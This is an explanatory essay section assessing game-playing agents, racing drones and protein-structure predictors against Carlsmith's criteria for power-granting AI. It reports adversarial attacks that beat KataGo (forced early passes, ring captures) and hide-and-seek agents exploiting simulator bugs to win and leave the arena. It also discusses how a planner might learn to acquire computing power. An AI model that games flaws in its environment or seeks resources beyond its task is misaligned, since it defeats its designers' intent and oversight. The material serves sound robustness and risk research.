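AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise when the game is over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with a model that MuZero learns from experience. It has three parts:

- The representation function converts recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
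- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The tree search works much as before, except that each point in the tree is a hidden state instead of a board position. To consider a move and a reply, MuZero applies the dynamics function twice. It never has to reconstruct the board.

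During training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game and uses the moves actually played to make predictions for each of the next five steps. It then adjusts all three functions together to bring the predicted rewards closer to the real ones, the predicted values closer to how the game turned out, and the move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. These predictions are the only constraint on the hidden state, so it doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen, and the model can ignore anything that doesn't help with them.

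The environment still gives MuZero the legal moves in the current position and the result of the game. MuZero gets neither inside the search, but its network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also played 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator to plan with, and outscored the previous best program in 42 of them. Its learned model of Go was accurate enough to support searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training. Extra search helped much less in the Atari games and stopped helping after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a less accurate model.

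### Could "gain more computing power" appear as a move?

Carlsmith names AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners. They plan only within a game, but his definition allows that. He also says AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models are limited to the Go board. For example, its models can't be used to answer his test question about having more computing power.

More computing power really would help AlphaGo to win. A version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors won 77% of its games against one running on 48 and 8. A person in AlphaGo's place, trying to win at all costs, would think about getting more machines. For AlphaGo to do so, its model would need at least:

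- an action that obtains computing power, such as renting a server
- something that represents how much computing power it has, so that the situation after the action differs from the one before
- a link between that amount and the result of the game, through deeper searches and better moves.

No arrangement of stones can represent any of these. Every branch of AlphaGo's search tree is a legal Go move and every node is a board position, so Carlsmith's verdict is correct. It applies to AlphaZero for the same reason.

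Carlsmith does not separately assess MuZero's strategic awareness. MuZero is a harder case because its hidden state could in principle represent anything that helps to predict reward. But modeling computing power, including servers and electricity, would not have improved its predictions in training. In board games, the search ran 800 simulations for every move, no available move could change that number, and nothing in the input referred to it.

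This could change if the rules of Go let a player give up a turn to double the length of its searches for the rest of the game, with each player's current allowance displayed beside the board. MuZero, trained by the same method, could plausibly learn when the trade was worth making. Its search would then evaluate acquiring computing power as a means to winning, without any change to the algorithm.

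Even the modified MuZero would fall well short of strategic awareness. It would treat computing power as one more resource in a game, and it would have no representation of who owned the machines or of the owners' ability to switch them off. But the example shows that the method sets no fixed limit on what the model covers, which depends on what the training environment contains and rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped the approach would lead to planning in real-world settings that have no perfect simulator, so MuZero's harmlessness is weak evidence about later systems that use the same method.

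Self-driving cars illustrate the difference between a system's world model and its action space. Carlsmith counts some of them as agentic planners but doubts that they have strategic awareness, though he says he hasn't investigated this. As he understands it, they combine route planning on a fairly crude map with short-term predictions of what other road users will do. Unlike a Go program, they can cause serious physical harm, but their models still don't include seizing power as an option.

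### How a weak player beats KataGo

Later research suggests that the programs' superhuman skill, which the discussion so far takes for granted, is less solid than their records against top players imply. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero and the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

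Their program, the adversary, started from random settings and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its tree search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search as it improved. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal settings.

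The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program.

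The researchers repeated the training against the modified KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, often until one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it did not remove the weakness. A visit here is one simulation in KataGo's tree search. These are the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing rule:

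| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The search uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions, which may be why searching longer corrects the mistake so slowly.

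The adversary loses to amateurs, although it beats a program that can defeat professionals. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned its strategy by studying records of its games. Playing without help from a computer, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

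### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained these rings. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. Their results for long searches, with the defended program using 65,536 visits per move, were:

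| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

All three winning adversaries still used a form of the ring attack. The variations looked minor to people, who found them no harder to defend against, but each defended program had failed to learn a rule that covered them all. An earlier version of KataGo with the first defence also lost to an adversary that used an unrelated trick. KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, a level at which it is superhuman, but did worse against longer searches.

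The defences did make attacks take more compute. After the nine rounds, one fresh adversary won 81% of its games against the defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking a known attack takes little compute compared with finding it, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

They built the program with a vision transformer to test whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, the type KataGo uses, which analyze the board by combining small local patterns. The new program had the same weakness, so they consider self-play a more likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds these rings on purpose, and so may never learn to judge them.

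### What "outperforms the best humans" can mean

KataGo clearly outperforms the best humans against people who play Go in the ordinary way, but not against people who have prepared specifically to beat it. KataGo's opponents can repeatedly steer the game to its weak point, whereas Stockfish's opponents rarely get the chance to exploit its trouble with fortresses.

The ambiguity affects Carlsmith's threshold because several of his tasks involve opponents. Companies and armies look for their rivals' weaknesses, and security teams study hackers' methods. A system could score above every human on a standard hacking test and still lose to defenders who had found a blind spot. Test results on such tasks may therefore overstate how well a system would do in a real conflict.

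It would be risky to rely on such weaknesses for protection. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo without limit and lose thousands of practice games without consequence, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats. Developers might be able to study a dangerous system this way before releasing it, but its victims could not. KataGo had also been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it for practice and analysis, yet the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. A system with a similar flaw could do a great deal of damage before anyone found the flaw. Carlsmith's threshold is deliberately inclusive, so ordinary performance is the better measure of whether a system meets it, even though a system that does may be easier to defeat than its record suggests.

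### The five questions applied to Go programs

1. What are they superhuman at? Winning at Go against opponents who play in the ordinary way. AlphaZero adds chess and shogi, with a separate network for each. MuZero also has a median score about 20 times that of human testers across the Atari games, but the testers were not necessarily the best players in the world.
2. Does the skill grant power, and to whom? Skill at Go gives its owner prestige and little else. The training method is worth more, since its owner can apply it to other problems, but a trained Go network cannot use it to build anything.
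3. Do they plan? Yes. They compare the predicted results of possible moves, and AlphaGo Zero is far weaker without its search. MuZero meets the condition with a model that it learned for itself.
4. What do their world models cover? One game at a time. AlphaGo and AlphaZero use the exact rules, while MuZero represents whatever helps it to predict rewards, values and good moves in the game it trained on.
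5. What can they act on? In Go, they can place a stone, pass or resign. In the Atari games, MuZero chooses among at most 18 controller actions.

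## Poker, strategy-game and drone-racing agents

Chess and Go leave out much of what makes real contests hard. Both players see the whole board, they take turns, and nothing moves while they think. In poker, players hide their cards and bluff. In strategy video games, opponents act at the same time and each sees only part of the map. A racing drone has to stay in the air while it decides where to go. Programs that handle these conditions come closer than chess or Go programs to doing the tasks on Carlsmith's list, and skill at flying also has military uses.

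### Pluribus and the arithmetic of bluffing

Pluribus, built by the computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, plays no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine two private cards with cards shared by the whole table and can bet any amount up to all their chips. In 2019 it beat professionals in six-player games. According to *PokerGPT* (2024), Pluribus extends an earlier program, Libratus, which defeated four top specialists in the two-player game over 120,000 hands.

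Libratus relies on a method called counterfactual regret minimisation:

1. The program plays a very large number of hands against itself.
2. At each decision it estimates how much better or worse each possible action would have done than its current strategy, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, its "regret".
3. The next time it reaches the same situation, it picks among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If raising has a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −20, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds.
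4. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

Pluribus also searches ahead during play. A two-player equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, but this guarantee does not hold with six players. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) explains that equilibria are even harder to compute with more players, and that a game can have many of them. The evidence for Pluribus's strength therefore comes from its results.

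Bluffing sounds like the social manipulation on Carlsmith's list, but a program can learn it as arithmetic. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100, holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. The opponent can call, risking $100 to win $200. If a fraction p of these bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

200p − 100(1 − p) = 300p − 100

which is zero when p is one third. If the player bluffs less often than that, the opponent can safely fold. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent profits by calling. Regret minimisation pushes a program towards the right frequency without any representation of what the opponent believes or fears. Pluribus cannot talk to anyone, either, unlike Cicero, a later agent that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy.

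*Rational AI* (2021) analyses the published records of Pluribus's play, which cover 67 games, each against five humans drawn from a pool of 13. The humans received money as an incentive, and everyone started each hand with the same number of chips. In an ordinary game, a player who wins early has more to bet with later. Pluribus could not carry winnings from one hand to the next, so the match did not test whether it could build up resources and use them.

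Its record has two qualifications. *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that one top professional finished roughly even with it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes that most players fold in the first round of betting, so a large share of six-player hands become two-player contests. It is unclear how well these programs would do if everyone stayed in.

Companies have since licensed versions of the poker research programs for entertainment, according to *Learning to Play*. In September 2025, *SpinGPT* reported that even leading general-purpose language models could not play poker competently from a prompt alone. It attributes this to their training data, which contain fewer good records of poker hands than of chess games.

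### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Google DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a game of building bases and commanding armies. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy a building in each other's base. In both games, players have to gather resources, scout for opponents they cannot see, and make decisions whose benefits come many minutes later.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the size of the problem with that of chess and Go:

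| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a typical game | 80 | 150 | About 20,000 |
| Actions available at each decision | About 35 | About 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Numbers needed to describe what the player sees | About 1,000 | About 6,000 | About 16,000 |

AlphaStar learned partly from human games and partly by reinforcement learning. It played against a league of agents, some of which DeepMind trained to beat specific others. Training against such a league should make an agent less likely to develop the kind of blind spot that KataGo had from playing only copies of itself. In 2018 AlphaStar won two-player test matches against some of the world's strongest players. Berner and colleagues describe AlphaStar's performance as professional-level and their own system's as superhuman.

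OpenAI Five trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. The team rewarded the network for winning and for intermediate events such as kills and collecting resources. The game's publisher kept changing the rules during the project, and the team performed more than twenty "surgeries" on the network so it could continue training without losing its skill.

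In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written code handled some of the work, including the order in which heroes bought items. The network received the game state as data, so it saw all the available information at once, whereas a person has to click around the screen to find it. Berner and colleagues do not think this biased the comparison much.

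OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days to find out whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of those games before the end, but the win rate is still 99.0% without them. Twenty-nine teams won at least once. The public games are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because the researchers who broke KataGo could play against it without limit and train a program on the results, which nobody could do in those four days.

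OpenAI shut the system down on April 22, 2019. It trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game in two months, using about a fifth of the computing power. The second agent won over 98% of its games against the original, which suggests the method could produce a stronger agent than the one the champions faced.

### Does AlphaStar plan?

Pluribus uses explicit search, as the chess and Go engines do, but AlphaStar and OpenAI Five do not. At each time step, their networks take in an observation, update an internal memory and output an action. Carlsmith says AlphaStar carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods, but he considers it an open question whether it comes close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on them.

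Suppose AlphaStar builds a second base early in a game. It may represent that the extra income will let it build a larger army in five minutes, and build the base for that reason. Or training may have strengthened a habit of building a base in similar situations, because doing so tended to lead to wins. The second explanation resembles Carlsmith's example of pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which is a reflex and not a plan. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in ordinary games, so watching more such games will not show which one is correct.

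Berner and colleagues collected two kinds of evidence about OpenAI Five that bear on the same question. One concerns how far into the future its training looked. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a factor γ for every time step of delay. The researchers express this as a horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a time step, 0.133 seconds. A reward that arrives after one full horizon counts for about 37% of an immediate one. They took an agent trained with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the original rose, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. Training can therefore shape actions by their effects many minutes later. But it could do so by building up good habits, without the finished agent representing those effects at all.

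The other evidence comes from small additional networks that the team trained to read OpenAI Five's internal memory and predict what would happen next, such as whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy tower. In the first game against OG, two heroes attacked a tower, and the predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose. It fell to zero when enemy heroes chased them away. Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan.

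That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the memory only recorded that two heroes were near a tower and then running from it. Reading information out of a network does not show that the network uses it to choose actions.

A stronger test would alter the agent's memory but not what it sees. Researchers could replace the part that predicts the tower's fall with the same part from a game in which the attack was about to fail. If the heroes then broke off the attack, that would show the prediction was guiding them. Jenner and colleagues ran a similar test on Leela's chess network by transplanting activations for the square of a future move.

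Another test for planning would be to change the consequences of an action, for example by adding a rule that second bases produce no income. An agent that plans would need to correct only one belief, and every decision that depended on it should change together. An agent with many separate habits would have to unlearn them one by one. Seeing the decisions change together would be good evidence of planning, but not seeing this would prove little, because an agent can plan with a model it can't update.

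Carlsmith's standard is looser than any of this. He points out that all complex thought consists of simpler steps, and that behaviour built from heuristics may still be relevantly similar to planning a trip. AlphaStar meets his condition, whatever its internal mechanism, if assuming that it plans helps us accurately predict what it does in unfamiliar situations.

The part of OpenAI Five that chose heroes did plan explicitly. Teams take turns choosing heroes before a game. OpenAI used the network to estimate the chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups, and a separate program searched the remaining choices for the pick with the best result against the opponent's best replies. Stockfish uses the same kind of search, and this example shows how easily engineers can add a planner to a network that may not have one.

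### What the hide-and-seek agents exploited

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world containing boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and seekers got the reverse. Agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place, but they received no direct reward for using the objects.

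Agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use boxes and ramps. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers thought the contest would end at that point.

By 380 million rounds, however, the seekers had found a flaw in the simulator that let an agent push itself in any direction, whether or not it was touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box, grab the box, and ride it to the shelter by pushing. Hiders learned to lock every box before they built anything. Agents also exploited other inaccuracies in the physics, and some hiders left the arena, screened by boxes.

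The designers specified all three actions but did not foresee what the agents could do with them. This complicates the argument made in the dispute about chess engines that a system is safe if someone can list its outputs and confirm that none is harmful. The list is enough for chess because the rules fix what each move does. In a richer environment, an equally short list of outputs can have effects that nobody has checked, and agents will learn in training to produce the ones that earn reward.

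Box surfing used the same actions as the agents' other strategies, and its effects stayed inside the simulation. No agent altered the program that kept score, because pushing, grabbing and locking simulated objects had no effect on it. Baker and colleagues call the range of strategies in this environment "inherently bounded" and doubt that it extends much beyond the ones they saw. A software bug that let simulated objects affect the computer running them would have widened that range without giving the agents any new actions.

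Most of the skill did not transfer, either. The team gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of object. These agents did better than agents starting from scratch on some tasks, such as placing boxes on marked sites, but were slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around a fixed object, even though hiders had been doing something similar for millions of rounds.

### Racing drones

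In drone racing, a pilot wearing video goggles steers a small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates. In 2022, the University of Zurich's Swift became the first system to beat champion-level pilots head to head. It used two cameras and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which sent the same kind of commands a human pilot sends. Swift won several races and set the fastest time on an indoor track, but its developers had used a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone from outside, to correct errors in its position estimates.

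Later teams tried to remove that support. In *On Your Own* (2025), a drone beat professional pilots in an arena with such equipment and was competitive with a champion in one without it. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delft University of Technology system that won an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, chose the track and allowed only one camera and a motion sensor.

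MonoRace works in three stages. A neural network marks which pixels in the camera image belong to a gate. Another program finds the gate's corners, compares them with where they should appear, and combines the result with motion sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and speed. A second, small neural network, with three layers of 64 units, turns that estimate into commands for the four motors 500 times per second. The team trained this network in a simulator that randomly varied the drone's physical properties so that the network would tolerate differences between the simulation and the real drone.

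The drone-racing method that Bahnam and colleagues describe uses a preloaded map, since it compares camera images with a flight plan containing the positions of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says the drone had no such map.

MonoRace, the AI drone racer, completed two laps in 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout tournament was 19.14 seconds. It eliminated three world champions, none of whom recorded a finishing time against it. It was less reliable when it flew faster. The version that won the time trial for AI teams crashed in two of its seven flights, while the most cautious version completed 88% of its 43 flights. MonoRace also could not detect other drones, and in a race between four AI drones it flew into one it was about to lap.

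By January 2026 the Delft team had won the multi-drone event at the next championship, but a human won the human-versus-AI final. Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* reports that world champion Minchan Kim beat the drone of another team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine match. They were tied after eight races, and in the ninth the drone hit a gate and could not recover. TII Racing had set the fastest lap of any AI team.

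Kim often let the autonomous drone take the lead early and flew carefully behind it, which gave Kim an advantage when it crashed. A researcher on the losing team told *Khaleej Times* (2026) that Kim could recover from a collision but their drone could not, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from a nearby drone could make it lose control. The best systems have therefore beaten champions on speed but do not yet beat them reliably. As with KataGo, the result depends partly on the opponent's strategy, in this case whether the pilot tries to fly faster or waits for a mistake.

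Drone racing is much harder when the course is unknown. Anduril, an American defence company, runs a competition in which every team has the same drone and nobody knows in advance where the gates will be. Lupa.cz's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes how one finalist, a Czech team, had its drone find one gate and fly through it cautiously before looking for the next. One of the developers compared this to a robot vacuum cleaner crossing a flat.

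### Air combat and the step from tactics to strategy

The same skills have attracted military interest. *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) calls the Abu Dhabi result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such fast flight has offensive and defensive uses, but hope most applications will be civilian.

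Small drones matter in war. TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO* describes a Pentagon programme that holds contests to choose cheap one-way attack drones for bulk orders. But those contests reward low cost and effectiveness against targets, which are different from the ability to fly quickly through gates.

In August 2020 the US defence research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, where a program from Heron Systems won all five of its simulated gun fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which real sensors could not do. In 2023 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. DARPA did not announce who had won, so these flights show that such software can control a real fighter but not that it outperforms the best pilots.

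Carlsmith's examples of tasks that grant power include military strategy, which means deciding which engagements to fight, with what forces and for what purpose. Flying a fighter is a matter of tactics, or how to win a particular engagement. Even if a program can fly a fighter perfectly, or soon will be able to, a commander still decides where to send the aircraft. Carlsmith also requires a system to come close to fully automating the task, and a piloting program automates only one part of fighting a war.

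A fair objection is that this only describes how far automation has got. Many decisions are made at levels between the pilot and the head of government, such as which aircraft attacks which target and how many should fly that day. There is no obvious point where tactics end, and engineers could automate these decisions one at a time. OpenAI Five already combines several levels within its game. A single training method taught it to fight individual battles, move heroes around the map, and avoid fights to gather resources when it is behind.

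That method worked because Dota 2 simulates everything that the higher-level decisions depend on. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams, provided that one side's gain is the other's loss and that computers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it in parallel. A dogfight fits this description fairly well, but a war does not, because its outcome depends on allies, supplies, public opinion and what governments will accept, and both sides may lose. Each level of command above the pilot requires a model of more of the world, including people, and making the pilot faster or more accurate does not provide that model.

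The distinction therefore holds for current systems and reflects more than the number of jobs that software has taken over, but it offers limited reassurance. Carlsmith's list gives only examples, and an air force whose software won every dogfight would gain real power even if people made all its strategic decisions. The software would also replace some of the human pilots whose cooperation a commander now needs. Another system that gained control of the aircraft would not need to be able to fly them itself.

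### The five questions applied to these agents

1. What are they superhuman at? Pluribus beats professionals at six-player poker, though its margin over the very best is less certain. OpenAI Five won at a restricted version of Dota 2, while AlphaStar reached professional level at StarCraft II. Racing drones have recorded faster times than champions but still lose matches to them.
2. Does the skill grant power, and to whom? Poker can earn money, for whoever owns the program and can find opponents willing to play it. Skill at the video games brings little beyond publicity. Piloting can give armed forces an advantage, but the people who choose the missions hold most of the resulting power.
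3. Do they plan? Pluribus does, through its search. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five may do so inside their networks, but the evidence does not settle it. MonoRace's control network probably does not, since it maps an estimate of the drone's state directly to motor commands, though nobody needs it to plan in order for it to fly well.
4. What do their world models cover? Cards and bets, the contents of one video game, or a drone's motion and the positions of the gates. Opponents appear only as players of the same game, and MonoRace in 2025 did not represent them at all.
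5. What can they act on? Pluribus can fold, call or raise, and the video-game agents can give orders to their own units. A drone controls four motors, which is a smaller set of outputs than OpenAI Five's. Yet it is the only one of these that can physically injure someone.

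## Protein structure predictors

Carlsmith lists scientific research among the tasks that grant power, and AI systems already do one part of it extremely well: they predict protein structures. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it.

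Scientists can cheaply read the order of a protein's residues from its gene, but measuring the protein's shape is slow. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) estimated that it takes months to years for a single protein. By 2021, experiments had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, while databases held billions of sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that, after decades of work, experimental structures covered 17% of the residues in human proteins.

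### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

One way to predict a protein's structure is to simulate the forces between its atoms, but this takes too much computation even for moderately large proteins. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, gets much of its information from evolutionary data instead.

Suppose a protein has a positively charged residue at position 12 and a negatively charged one at position 80, and their attraction helps hold the folded chain together. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two residues repel each other, and the protein may stop working unless position 80 also changes. Across many species, the two positions will therefore tend to change together. A program can find such pairs and predict that the residues are close together in the folded protein, even when they are far apart along the chain.

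AlphaFold 2 works through these steps (distances are in ångströms, written Å, each one ten-billionth of a metre):

1. It searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position. It also looks for known structures of similar proteins.
2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of residues. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 entries, each of which is a list of numbers describing how two residues relate to each other.
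3. A neural network with 48 blocks refines both tables. Patterns in the aligned sequences update the pairs, and the pairs influence how the network processes the sequences. The network also updates pairs in triangles. If residue A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 10 Å apart, so two sides of a triangle limit the third.
4. A structure module turns the result into coordinates. It starts with every residue at the same point and facing the same way, then moves and rotates each one. It can break the chain while it does this, which lets it correct one region without disturbing the rest.
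5. The program feeds its output back into the network and repeats the process several times.
6. It outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens, along with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each residue.

The program takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 residues, not counting the database search.

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. They also used an early version to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, then trained a new network on a mixture of the high-confidence predictions and the experimental structures. In training, they adjusted the network to reduce the errors between its output and these structures, whereas the game-playing agents learned by trying actions in an environment.

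The confidence score is important because most users have no experimental structure to check the prediction against. On 10,795 protein chains not in the training data, the score's correlation with actual accuracy was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy drops sharply when the program finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and finding more than about 100 helps very little.

### Accuracy and the public database

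The main test of these programs is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years. Laboratories give the organisers sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. One common measure places the predicted structure over the real one, finds the distance d between the two positions of each residue, and calculates

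RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

where n is the number of residues. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 Å by this measure, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, and the next best method had 2.8 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

By 2024, predicting the overall fold of a single protein domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit) was nearly a solved problem. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictions had the right fold for every target. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) cautions that this applies mainly to proteins with at least a distant relative of known structure. Complexes of several molecules are much harder to predict. Half of those in the 2024 CASP round received only partially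 good predictions, and more than 30% proved highly difficult.

It is unclear who the "best humans" are at this task, because nobody can work out a protein's shape just by looking at its sequence. The human competitors are experts who use software, usually including AlphaFold. In the 2024 round, the automatic AlphaFold 3 server came second on single domains when assessors ranked groups by their first-choice predictions, practically level with the best expert teams. However, an expert team that relied mainly on other methods did significantly better than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies bound to their targets. The systems are therefore superhuman at predicting the shapes of most single proteins, but not at every kind of structure prediction.

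Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gives free access to over 260 million predictions. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that the database has added almost two million high-confidence complexes. In September 2026 the database gained more than 12,000 further complexes from viruses, partly to support research on vaccines and antiviral drugs.

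### AlphaFold 3 and the newest predictors

AlphaFold 2 handles only proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 makes less use of related sequences and replaces its predecessor's structure module with a diffusion model. During training, the researchers add random noise to the positions of real atoms, and the network learns to recover the original positions. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise in steps. Different random starts give different answers, so the program usually produces 25 structures and ranks them.

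*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed small molecules within 2 Å of their true positions on proteins in 80.5% of cases in one standard test set, and in 93.2% when users told it where the molecule binds. The paper also notes concerns that some test cases resemble the training data too closely.

The diffusion method introduced a new kind of error, in which the program can output a plausible but false structure for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, though usually with very low confidence. It also sometimes places atoms on top of one another. In a test of small molecules, its output had the wrong handedness somewhere in 4.4% of cases, meaning that part of the molecule was a mirror image of the correct arrangement.

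Newer systems can also help design molecules. In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences instead of human text. Its researchers used it to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, and the designs worked in laboratory tests. Biohub says the computer search took days and would otherwise have taken months or years. It also released 1.1 billion predicted structures. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes the release as a vast expansion of the known protein universe, although "known" is too strong a word for structures that nobody has measured.

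Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced its own drug-design system in February 2026. The company says the system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the cases least like the training data, and that it is better than the best physics-based methods at predicting how strongly a small molecule will bind. These are the company's own results. For comparison, Abriata and Dal Peraro called predictions of binding strength in the 2024 CASP round "totally unreliable".

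### How much of a drug project does the predictor do?

Carlsmith requires an advanced system to come close to fully automating a task that grants power. Structure prediction is only one step in scientific research, and a drug project shows how large that step is. The stages vary between projects and often overlap, but a typical one looks like this:

| Stage | What the predictor does | What people do |
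|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a disease and a protein to target | Supplies the shapes of possible targets | Decide which disease to treat and find evidence that the protein matters |
| 2. Find the target's shape | Almost everything, for most single proteins | Check uncertain regions and decide which shape is relevant |
| 3. Find molecules that attach to it | Predicts how candidates would fit | Choose candidates, run other software and test the results |
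| 4. Improve the best molecules | Little until recently; newer systems predict binding strength | Make new versions and measure their properties |
| 5. Test in cells and animals | Nothing | Run the experiments and judge whether the drug is safe enough to try |
| 6. Test in patients | Nothing | Recruit patients, give them the drug and follow their health |
| 7. Win approval and manufacture the drug | Nothing | Deal with regulators, build supply chains and sell it |

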